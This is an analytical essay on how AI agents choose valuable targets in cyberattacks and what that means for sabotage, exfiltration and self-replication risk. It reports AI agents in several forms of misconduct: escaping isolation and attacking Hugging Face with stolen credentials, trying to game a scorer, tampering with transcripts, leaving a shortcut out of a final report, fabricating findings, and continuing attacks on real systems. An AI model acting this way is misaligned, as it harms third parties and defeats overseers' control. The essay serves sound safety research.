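A correct flag doesn't show that the agent chose a good target or even attacked it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used records of each run to trace where the flag came from. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted 240 challenges from four benchmarks and produced 1,056 correct flags.

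| How the agent got the flag | Share of correct flags |
|---|---|
| By attacking the target | 72.9% |
| By working it out, with reasoning that people checked | 10.9% |
| By neither | 16.2% |

Language models classified the steps, and security researchers checked a sample of 92 cases. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without an attack.

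Counting only flags from observed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6%. These are apparently percentage points, since the 286 flags that came without an observed attack equal about 21% of all the runs the researchers could evaluate.

The challenge simply exposed the flag in 151 of the unsupported cases. The agent remembered the answer or looked it up in only 17. One agent couldn't reach its target because of a network fault, so it copied the flag from the organisers' published solution. Another said that a challenge was well known and gave the flag without running the program that contained it.

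Leaks can matter more when agents are free to search the web. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, another 2026 benchmark, in which web access raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. The agent got several of its flags from public solutions.

Another reason an exposed flag is poor evidence of value judgement is that flags usually have a recognisable format, and the agent knows it is looking for one. Picking one out requires much less understanding than seeing that an ordinary-looking settings file would give access to a company's payroll.

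Some unintended routes suggest good judgement. Koyalwar found that half of all successes departed from the intended path, and 27% used a different exploit. In one run, the agent had a working attack but noticed an exposed credential and used that instead. Recognising this quicker way to its goal is a useful part of judging value. The agent's final report didn't mention the credential, so a reader would have thought it used the intended attack.

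Agents also took flags from the test equipment. In the Wiz and Irregular experiment, an agent that had run out of ideas explored its surroundings and found a database containing the flag. Koyalwar saw several similar cases and thinks the models had mistaken the equipment for part of the challenge. Choosing that database was a shrewd way to get the flag, but it doesn't show whether the agent could find something valuable on the website.

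### Luck and repeated runs

An agent can also succeed by luck. In one of Wiz and Irregular's challenges, anyone who guessed the name of a website folder could open it. The agents wrote their own lists of likely names and failed when the list left out the right one, so the agents that succeeded may have judged the website no better than those that failed.

On this challenge and two others, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

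1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Four attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 30%, and a 97% chance if it is 60%. Irregular counts such challenges as solved because a real attacker can often try again with little effort, but an agent inside a monitored network may not get four attempts.

### Scoring discoveries instead of completed tasks

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose scoring every valid vulnerability an agent reports. Most of the team work for Ethiack, a company that sells security testing. They annotated 108 vulnerabilities in three deliberately insecure web applications and told agents to find as many as possible. One application contained 20 vulnerabilities, although the benchmark it came from normally awards a single flag.

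A language model compares each report with the list of known vulnerabilities. A matching algorithm then credits each vulnerability only once, so an agent gains nothing by reporting the same one in different words. The chosen model made about one mistake when checked against 50 findings that experts had classified.

This method penalises false alarms, which a flag-based score does not count. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the best overall results, but nearly a fifth of its distinct reports were wrong. Some apparent false alarms may be real flaws missing from the list, so Conde and colleagues recommend that experts review unmatched reports and update the list regularly.

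Each combination of model and scaffold ran three times on each application, and none found every flaw in a single run. Pooling the three runs nearly doubled the recall of the Strix scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall would have tripled if no two runs had found the same flaw, so chance strongly influenced which flaws each run found. For another scaffold, PentAGI, pooling added so many false alarms that its combined score for precision and recall fell.

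The protocol also awards more points for more severe flaws: 50 for a critical one, 30 for high, 15 for medium and 3 for low. Since the agents had to find everything, these points don't directly test ranking. But the researchers plotted how Claude Code's points accumulated during its runs, and the number of valid findings and the severity points both rose at a fairly steady rate. An agent that found the most serious flaws first would have gained points quickly at the start and more slowly later.

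The steady rise suggests that Claude Code wasn't prioritizing the worst flaws, although it may have had no way to know how serious a flaw was before finding it. It also had no reason to find critical flaws early, because each one earned 50 points no matter when the agent found it.

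## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the environment and the targets. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents chose their own target while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. They got onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and broke into its production systems.

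Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

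OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board. Most of the agents that used it had reached a dead end. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, though they hadn't intended this. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

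### What the agents treated as valuable

OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but it let them install software through a shared internal service. One agent noticed that the service's records showed what other agents had fetched, and judged this important. Agents began leaving messages for each other in the service and later used a flaw in it to reach the internet. The service gave them more leverage than anything else in their surroundings, but this was easy to recognise because they could reach very little else outside their own machines.

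The agents' later choices were harder. The agent that founded the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, containing another model's attempts at a related benchmark, CyberGym, and asked whether anyone had a login. A day later, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Before sharing them on the board, it confirmed that the accounts could upload material as well as read it. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones.

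Checking for write access was a judgement about what that access could make possible, since agents at that point mostly wanted to read restricted datasets, which doesn't require it. The check proved useful the next morning, when 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal other data, including credentials for the production systems. The agent may have foreseen this kind of use, or it may have followed a general rule that more privileges are better, which requires no understanding of this particular system.

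The discovery led agents to rank their options explicitly. One agent called the discovery more important than its current project and switched to Hugging Face. Hundreds of others did the same, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

Many of the agents gave little thought to joining the attack, and often took whatever role was open without considering whether it would help with their own tasks. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The count of 700 participants therefore overstates how many agents separately judged that Hugging Face was worth attacking.

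One of the board's main coordinators was more careful, and handled a long shot much as a sensible human investigator would. It was pursuing the possibility that Hugging Face might be running the programs the agents were supposed to attack, which would let the agents swap in easier ones. It told other agents that this was unlikely and asked them to report negative results too. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

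Agents also weighed the value of information against their own chances of success. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the others, and coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left because they had the least to lose. One agent decided against such an experiment after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases, with a risk of perhaps more than 20% that the agent would fail its own task. The figures were guesses, but the agent was right to weigh the experiment's possible benefit to others against the risk to its own task.

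### What they took from Hugging Face

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging. This kind of access would be useful for almost any goal.

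The agents' choice of customer content was much narrower. They opened only five customers' datasets, and the names and files of all five suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. So the agents were choosing content to suit their goal rather than taking anything that looked sensitive. But they may not have needed to understand much about Hugging Face to do this, because the dataset names could have shown them which ones were relevant, as the file names did in the New York University experiment.

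An agent can also recognise something valuable and leave it alone. One agent found a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided on ethical grounds not to use it for that, although it kept using other stolen credentials. Someone who saw only its actions might conclude that it hadn't noticed what the key could do.

### Three accounts of the aim

In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Hugging Face similarly concluded from its reconstruction that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the software that would decide whether they had passed. In its technical report, published the same day as theirs, OpenAI still described the agents as looking for solutions.

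According to all three accounts, the agents were trying to cheat. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent hadn't gone rogue and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". The accounts differ on what the agents needed in order to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues studied the 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. They had other AI agents read the reasoning each one wrote as it worked and tag every motive they could detect.

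| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents sought both information about the scorer and solutions or records. When the analysis agents had to name a primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to distinguish, because an agent might seek records of other attempts to see how the scorer had treated them.

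The investigators' account is probably closer to the truth. Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aim from their actions, and the same datasets would have attracted agents with either motive. Many of the agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a legitimate solution. But some of the most influential agents may have had a different motive from the majority. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of earlier attempts at its own task might contain new ideas, even if they had all failed.

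As in the dairy example, whether the agents judged value well depends on their goal, and accounts differ on what that was. Hugging Face was a sensible place to look if they wanted benchmark solutions, and they picked out the relevant datasets. But if they wanted to understand the scorer, they put enormous effort into a place where they learned little about it.

The 66 agents that wanted shared infrastructure or credentials are harder to assess. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and only vaguely hoped to find something interesting to share. Gaining access first and looking for a use later is reasonable for an agent that knows little about its surroundings, but it requires very little judgement about what is there.

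### An answer they thought was worthless

The agents already had a way to pass. Within an hour of the board's creation, one of them suggested how to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that the method worked. But the agents didn't think they could use it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, the records of their actions, to see whether they had obtained the flag through the specified weakness.

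OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. But agents came to believe that seeing a calculated flag was "poisoning" their chances, and hundreds of them worked on ways to get past the nonexistent check. That work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The belief was mistaken but reasonable. The task instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and said that they would fail if they used any other approach. Given that belief, it made sense for them to place a low value on the calculated flags and a high value on information about the scorer. Much like the agent in an earlier example that holds an administrator password but believes it is an ordinary one, they ranked things sensibly but misunderstood one of the things they were ranking.

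The agents also had no easy way to discover the mistake. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never learned its score and couldn't tell the others. Some agents sent a little information about the scorer to the board after they had finished, but the agents went on believing in the check.

Sharing information made this worse. The board's founder passed the belief on in its notes to a successor, which then organised hundreds of agents around it. Agents on the board did correct some other errors. One agent predicted, on thin evidence, when the agents' software environments would next restart, and others soon showed that it was wrong because they could see the restarts happen. None of them could see the scorer at work, so the mistaken belief spread without anyone finding evidence against it.

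Correcting the belief might have prevented most of the attack, since an agent with a passing answer has little need for solutions or the scorer's code. It might not have stopped the agents that joined to explore or help their peers.

### What the case shows about a single agent

Because the agents pooled their discoveries, it is hard to tell how well any one of them judged value. Suppose each of 700 agents had only a one-in-200 chance of noticing that a particular credential was useful. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one agent would notice is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. That agent could then tell the rest. A group of agents that each judge value poorly can therefore look perceptive, especially to a victim that sees only the attempts that reach it. Hugging Face's reconstruction refers to a single agent throughout its summary.

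The agents also divided the judgement between them. The founder of the board decided that the restricted dataset might be worth having, and 38148c then found the credentials. About 19 hours later, 38148c also found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. This is better evidence of individual ability, although another agent had already chosen the target.

Hugging Face may also have been somewhat familiar to the agents. It is a well-known host of AI datasets, so a model could guess from general knowledge that it might hold benchmark material. OpenAI describes a May training run in which an agent needed a missing file, reasoned that it might have come from Hugging Face, and used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it.

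About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Parts of the research model's training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings when the expected tools didn't work. It had also trained during a period when agents were using an earlier message board. It may therefore have learned to value shared services and stray credentials before it started on ExploitGym. If so, the attack shows less about its ability to work out what matters from scratch.

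OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is evidence about the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure, but a model that stays within bounds under those instructions may be just as able to recognise a valuable credential.

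### How reliable the investigation is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the work. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. But OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the research model themselves, so they couldn't test how it would have acted if, for example, someone had told it the truth about the scorer.

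The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators didn't notice any deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have. They also made their own mistakes. For example, until their third visit they thought that "PHASEONE", part of the name of two leading agents, referred to a stage of a project.

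The motive figures are particularly uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the analysis agents' classifications carefully. The finding that OpenAI's agents had a way to calculate the flags is much more certain, because it is based on messages those agents posted and on a test of the method against a real flag.

Some transcript entries are false because agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyze its log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the attack, and separate real damage from decoy activity, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

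### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later raised the number of incidents to four. In every incident, evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

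In one of these tests, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company in four runs, so it attacked the real one and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar mistake by one of its models in a test run by Irregular, the company behind the domain-wide test of ten websites. The models had correctly matched the name to their target but hadn't recognised that the target was real. This only partly excuses Opus 4.7, because in all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.

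In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one. It later noticed that this machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped. The model had apparently chosen the machine because it could get in, and only afterwards considered whether anything there would help it find the flag.

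AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the permitted scope, a situation similar to ExploitGym's impossible tasks. But in some runs, agents acted outside that scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

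In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The power to approve changes to public software gives an attacker leverage, much as an administrator account does, and the agent had to work out for itself who held that power.

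## Intrusions in which people directed AI agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Criminals and state-backed groups have also used AI agents to break into organisations. In these cases a person usually chose the victim, and the agents decided much of what to do once inside.

AI companies and security firms describe these intrusions in threat reports. One of the most disputed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

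### What GTG-1002 left to Claude

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so it measures Claude's share of the activity rather than its share of the important decisions. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of what data to take and keep.

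Between those approvals, Claude made several choices that involved judging what was valuable. In one network, it picked out high-value systems, including databases. It worked out which credentials gave access to which services and identified accounts with high privileges. At one technology company, it searched the data for proprietary information and sorted its findings by intelligence value.

Some of this required little judgement. Claude learned what the credentials gave access to by trying them on the systems it had found, and high-privilege accounts are valuable in almost any organisation. Sorting a company's information by intelligence value is harder, because that value depends on what the company does and what the spies want to know.

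But Claude seems to have done at least some of the sorting after it had taken the data. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude downloaded the complete results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. A person then approved the final selection. Claude's part took 2 to 6 hours and the person's took 5 to 20 minutes, about 4–5% of the total. An agent that can copy everything first doesn't need to rank well, because a bad ranking wastes only some of the reviewer's time. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with Claude's ranking, which would be the best evidence of its quality.

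The operators also hid their purpose by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude may therefore have ranked some of its finds according to the wrong goal. A security tester would probably highlight a list of customers' passwords, while a spy might prefer an unreleased design.

### Worthless finds reported as valuable

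Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Mistakes like these lower an agent's precision. Presenting public information as a critical discovery is the clearer error of value judgement, because a spy gains nothing by stealing what anyone can read. To recognise that information is public, an agent must know something about the world outside the network. Reporting a credential that doesn't work could be an error of recognition, since an expired password looks just like a current one. If Claude invented the credential, the error was fabrication rather than misjudgement of a real object.

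Anthropic doesn't say how many of Claude's finds were false, so Claude's precision is unknown. Its recall is also unknown, because nobody has listed the valuable things it overlooked.

Later attackers built checks into their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal group that retested whether its agents' findings gave working access before adding them to a report. This catches bad credentials effectively because a login either works or fails, but no equally simple test can show whether a document is worth stealing.

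### Choosing what to steal and how much to demand

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude could make strategic decisions, "such as deciding which data to exfiltrate". Claude also analysed the victims' financial data to work out how much ransom to demand.

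Setting a ransom requires estimating how much publication would hurt the victim and how much the victim can afford to pay. The first estimate is a value judgement from the victim's point of view. Staff medical records, for example, may be useless to a thief but very damaging to an employer if published. Financial records mainly help with the second estimate, which is closer to accounting.

The case is weak evidence that Claude did either well. Nobody can observe the most that a victim would have paid, so a payment wouldn't prove that Claude had set the right amount. Anthropic also doesn't make clear how often the criminal overruled Claude. In its later report on GTG-1002, Anthropic describes people as "very much in the loop" in the earlier attacks.

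### An agent's written reasons for choosing its targets

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published some of an attacking agent's reasoning, which investigators usually have to infer from the agent's actions. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its operator had apparently let it choose its targets.

The agent first considered a program with 84 installations it found online. Only one was vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent noted that the number it could exploit was "probably 0" and looked for something bigger. It compared ten product families by how widely organisations used them, and looked at the severity of known flaws and the popularity of public exploit code. It chose a program with about 647,000 installations, 25,209 of them in China.

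It then sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations and probed roughly 40. Three had vulnerable versions, but none of them allowed the attack. The agent scanned more than 50 others and found none that allowed it either.

This is a clear example of an agent ranking targets, and its reasons were sensible but incomplete. The expected number of successful attacks is

Expected successes = number of installations × share open to the attack

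The agent had a good count of installations, but a flaw's severity and the software's popularity are weak evidence of what share of installations is open to attack. The agent's first choice had just failed because the attack needed particular settings. The second attack also needed particular settings, but the agent noticed this only after choosing it.

The choice may still have been better than the result suggests. If a random sample of 50 installations contained no suitable ones, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, or about 1,500 of the installations in China. Unit 42 also concludes that the attacks narrowly failed.

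In the reasoning Unit 42 published, the agent considered how many targets it might break into, but not what they contained. Its operator had more success attacking manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The operator also returned to one Malaysian government body over several days, which suggests a particular interest in it.

The agent's most damaging mistake was failing to protect its operator's assets. When asked to share files, it made the operator's whole home folder public, including keys, target lists and records of its own reasoning, which is how Unit 42 got them. An agent with good value judgement should have recognised that this folder was among the most sensitive things it could reach.

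### What attackers delegated in 2026

According to Anthropic, the people behind many of the later intrusions may not have understood each victim's systems or how to find valuable information in them. They left that to the AI. People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

This shows that attackers now let agents judge what is valuable, but not that agents do it well. Much of the theft also required little choice about what to take. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, typically went straight for customer databases. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. An agent could target such databases by following a fixed rule, without understanding the victim's business.

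Attackers also wanted their victims' keys to AI services, which they could sell or use to run their own agents, including in later attacks. The victim would pay for that use, and the activity would appear to come from the victim. One group that broke into an AI vendor's test system took the keys first, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether a person or an agent chose to do so.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion case, investigated by Unit 42, in which the attacker used several specialised agents. One agent sorted stolen credentials, code and settings and identified which systems these would give access to, according to *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026). Few published accounts of real attacks describe anything so close to a separate agent for judging value.

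The agents found credentials in the company's code and used them to enter the system where it kept its other credentials, including those of administrators. That system was an excellent leverage point, but choosing it was not difficult, because such systems have the same purpose in every organisation. The human attacker set the goals, assessed which routes had worked and made the most important decisions.

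In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described further campaigns that Unit 42 had tracked. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reported more than ten between July and September. At a US hospitality and gaming company, an agent saw the names of some storage areas and immediately went for payment and financial data. It may have judged the storage areas' value by their names, as models did in the laboratory file tests, or it may have been following orders. In these campaigns, people made the strategic decisions, such as telling an agent to go after the payment system.

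The reports give more precise figures for speed than for the quality of agents' choices.

| Case | What happened | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliate (Anthropic) | From one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Another affiliate (Anthropic) | Theft of more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
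| Extortion case (Cruz and colleagues) | An intrusion that would normally take people about two weeks | Under 10 hours |
| One of the later campaigns (Faisal) | From first access to a map of the victim's cloud, website and databases | 140 minutes of activity |

In one of the later campaigns, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. At that rate, an agent can check about 17 places in the time a person takes to check one. This speed, like a large token budget, reduces the agent's need to choose well where to look.

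### Doubts about the reports

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 when it appeared. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces other defenders could use to look for the same attack. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered these critics directly. Its September 2026 report includes such indicators for several groups, which makes the newer cases easier to check, but not GTG-1002.

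TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give these attackers what they want "90% of the time". But Anthropic's 80–90% is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it obeyed. Anthropic also explained that the attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers and hiding the wider purpose of each task.

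Other researchers said agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. That is no longer true, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models have completed attacks on simulated networks without help. These results make Anthropic's account more plausible but can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

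Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using a freely available agent framework. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on defending against intrusions run with similar software.

All of these companies sell AI models or security products, so they benefit if readers think AI attacks are formidable. Some of their critics have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, who told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes. The most credible findings are probably those that don't serve the interests of the company reporting them, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude made up data and Unit 42's finding that the DeepSeek agent's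 attacks all failed.

Cornelißen compared two versions of the September extortion report and found that Unit 42 had corrected it a day after the first version. Unit 42 originally called the case a ransomware attack, which normally means that the attacker encrypts the victim's files, but changed this to an intrusion. Cornelißen also argues that the only evidence of AI involvement is the extortionist's own claim during negotiations.

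Cruz and colleagues also list signs of agent use that they observed themselves, including simultaneous requests to several AI models and structured notes that passed information between agents. These signs support the use of agents fairly well, but the claim that the attacker used the most advanced models rests on the extortionist's word.

### Which attacks investigators see

Investigators can study only the attacks that somebody detects. One Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them. The data therefore exclude attackers whom Anthropic missed or who used another company's model.

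Known intrusions could make agents look less discerning than they are if defenders detect indiscriminate searches more often than selective ones. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions, searching everything in half of them and going straight to a few valuable files in the other half. If defenders detect 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, they will know of 30 indiscriminate intrusions and five selective ones. About 86% of the known intrusions will involve an agent that searched everything, although only half of all the intrusions did.

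Published cases may overstate how well agents judge what is valuable. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. An agent that collected worthless files would be less likely to appear in such a report.

Even in the published cases, it is unclear how much of the work people did. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, but not what they discuss among themselves, do by hand or ask another company's model. Unit 42 recovered no instructions to the DeepSeek agent beyond the initial task, so it can't rule out that the operator guided some of the agent's later choices. The harm an attack causes is also weak evidence of the agent's judgement, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's September report.

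## How far this ability leads towards sabotage, exfiltration and power-seeking

When criminals and spies used AI agents, people supplied the motive and usually chose the victim. An agent acting alone would have to make more of those decisions itself, and researchers want to know whether measuring value judgement would give early warning that an agent could do so. Pistillo and Stix's strict definition limits precursors to skills without which the harmful act is impossible. Value judgement does not meet this definition for sabotage, exfiltration or power-seeking, because an agent could carry out some version of each without it. The skill matters far more when the harm has to be targeted, quick or hard to notice.

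| Route to harm | What value judgement adds | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging its own assigned work | Very little | Skill at the task, and a flaw that reviewers miss |
| Destroying everything within reach | Nothing | Broad access |
| Disabling one critical component | Knowing which one to disable | Access, and knowledge of how the component fails |
| Copying data in bulk | Nothing until somebody sorts the data | Access, time and storage |
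| Copying a small selection of data | Knowing what to take | Access |
| Copying its own model elsewhere | Little, since it already knows what it wants | The model's files, and computers to run them on |
| Seizing control of systems | Recognising leverage points | Technical skill, and a way to keep control |
| Receiving control from people | Little | People's trust |

### Sabotage

An agent that sabotages its own assigned work doesn't have to discover what matters, because it already knows that from the assignment. If the dairy asks an agent to write its payroll software, for example, the agent could add an error that underpays the staff.

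AISI has studied sandbagging, a related behaviour in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, some models could do this when told to, while performing normally on harmless tasks. Even open-weight models several generations behind the best ones could do it, though they would probably have struggled to find their way around a corporate network. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none.

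Agents can also do damage without choosing a target. On July 4, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's agents used the company's shared software service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) doesn't suggest that they intended the outage. An agent with an administrator account could delete everything it can reach without knowing what any of it is for.

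Disabling one critical component is much harder to do blindly. Suppose a company has 2,000 machines, and three of them can each stop production. An agent that disables ten machines at random has about a 1.5% chance of hitting at least one of the three. It would have to disable more than 400 to have an even chance, and by then somebody would surely have noticed. But the agent may not need good judgement even here, because a person could name the target or the agent could find the company's own crown jewels analysis.

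### Exfiltration

How much it helps a thief to judge what is valuable depends on how much data the thief can copy. If the dairy has 1,000 gigabytes of files, 10 of them valuable, and an agent can copy 50 before somebody stops it, a random selection will include half a gigabyte of valuable material on average, while a perfect ranking will let the agent take all 10. If the agent can copy all 1,000, ranking adds nothing, and the agent can sort the files later. The bulk thefts of customer databases by criminals linked to ShinyHunters were closer to this case.

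AI companies also worry that a model could copy itself. To do so, it would need its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough computing power to run them. AISI built RepliBench (2025) to measure the skills involved. Its tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto the new machines, and keeping it running there. In one task, an agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

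The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The five best models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at copying a model onto new machines and keeping it there.

An agent can average 60% across the stages and still have a very low chance of completing the whole sequence. With a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If its chances were 90% at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. A real attempt would be harder, because AISI's tasks are simplified and the agent would also have to go unnoticed.

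RepliBench's tests of self-replication provide little evidence about whether an agent can judge what is valuable. An agent trying to copy itself may have to find its weights, but it doesn't have to work out that it needs them. Self-replication is therefore a dangerous ability that can improve a great deal even if the agent rarely has to judge what is valuable.

AISI doesn't appear to have published component scores for later models, and models have improved so much since 2025 that the old scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have also turned to the threat from agents that work inside AI companies, which avoid several of RepliBench's obstacles. Such an agent already runs on the company's computers, so it doesn't have to buy computing power or pass an identity check to start operating without permission.

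### Agents inside four AI companies

METR investigated that possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings under three questions: what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether an attempt could succeed despite safeguards. *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calls these means, motive and opportunity.

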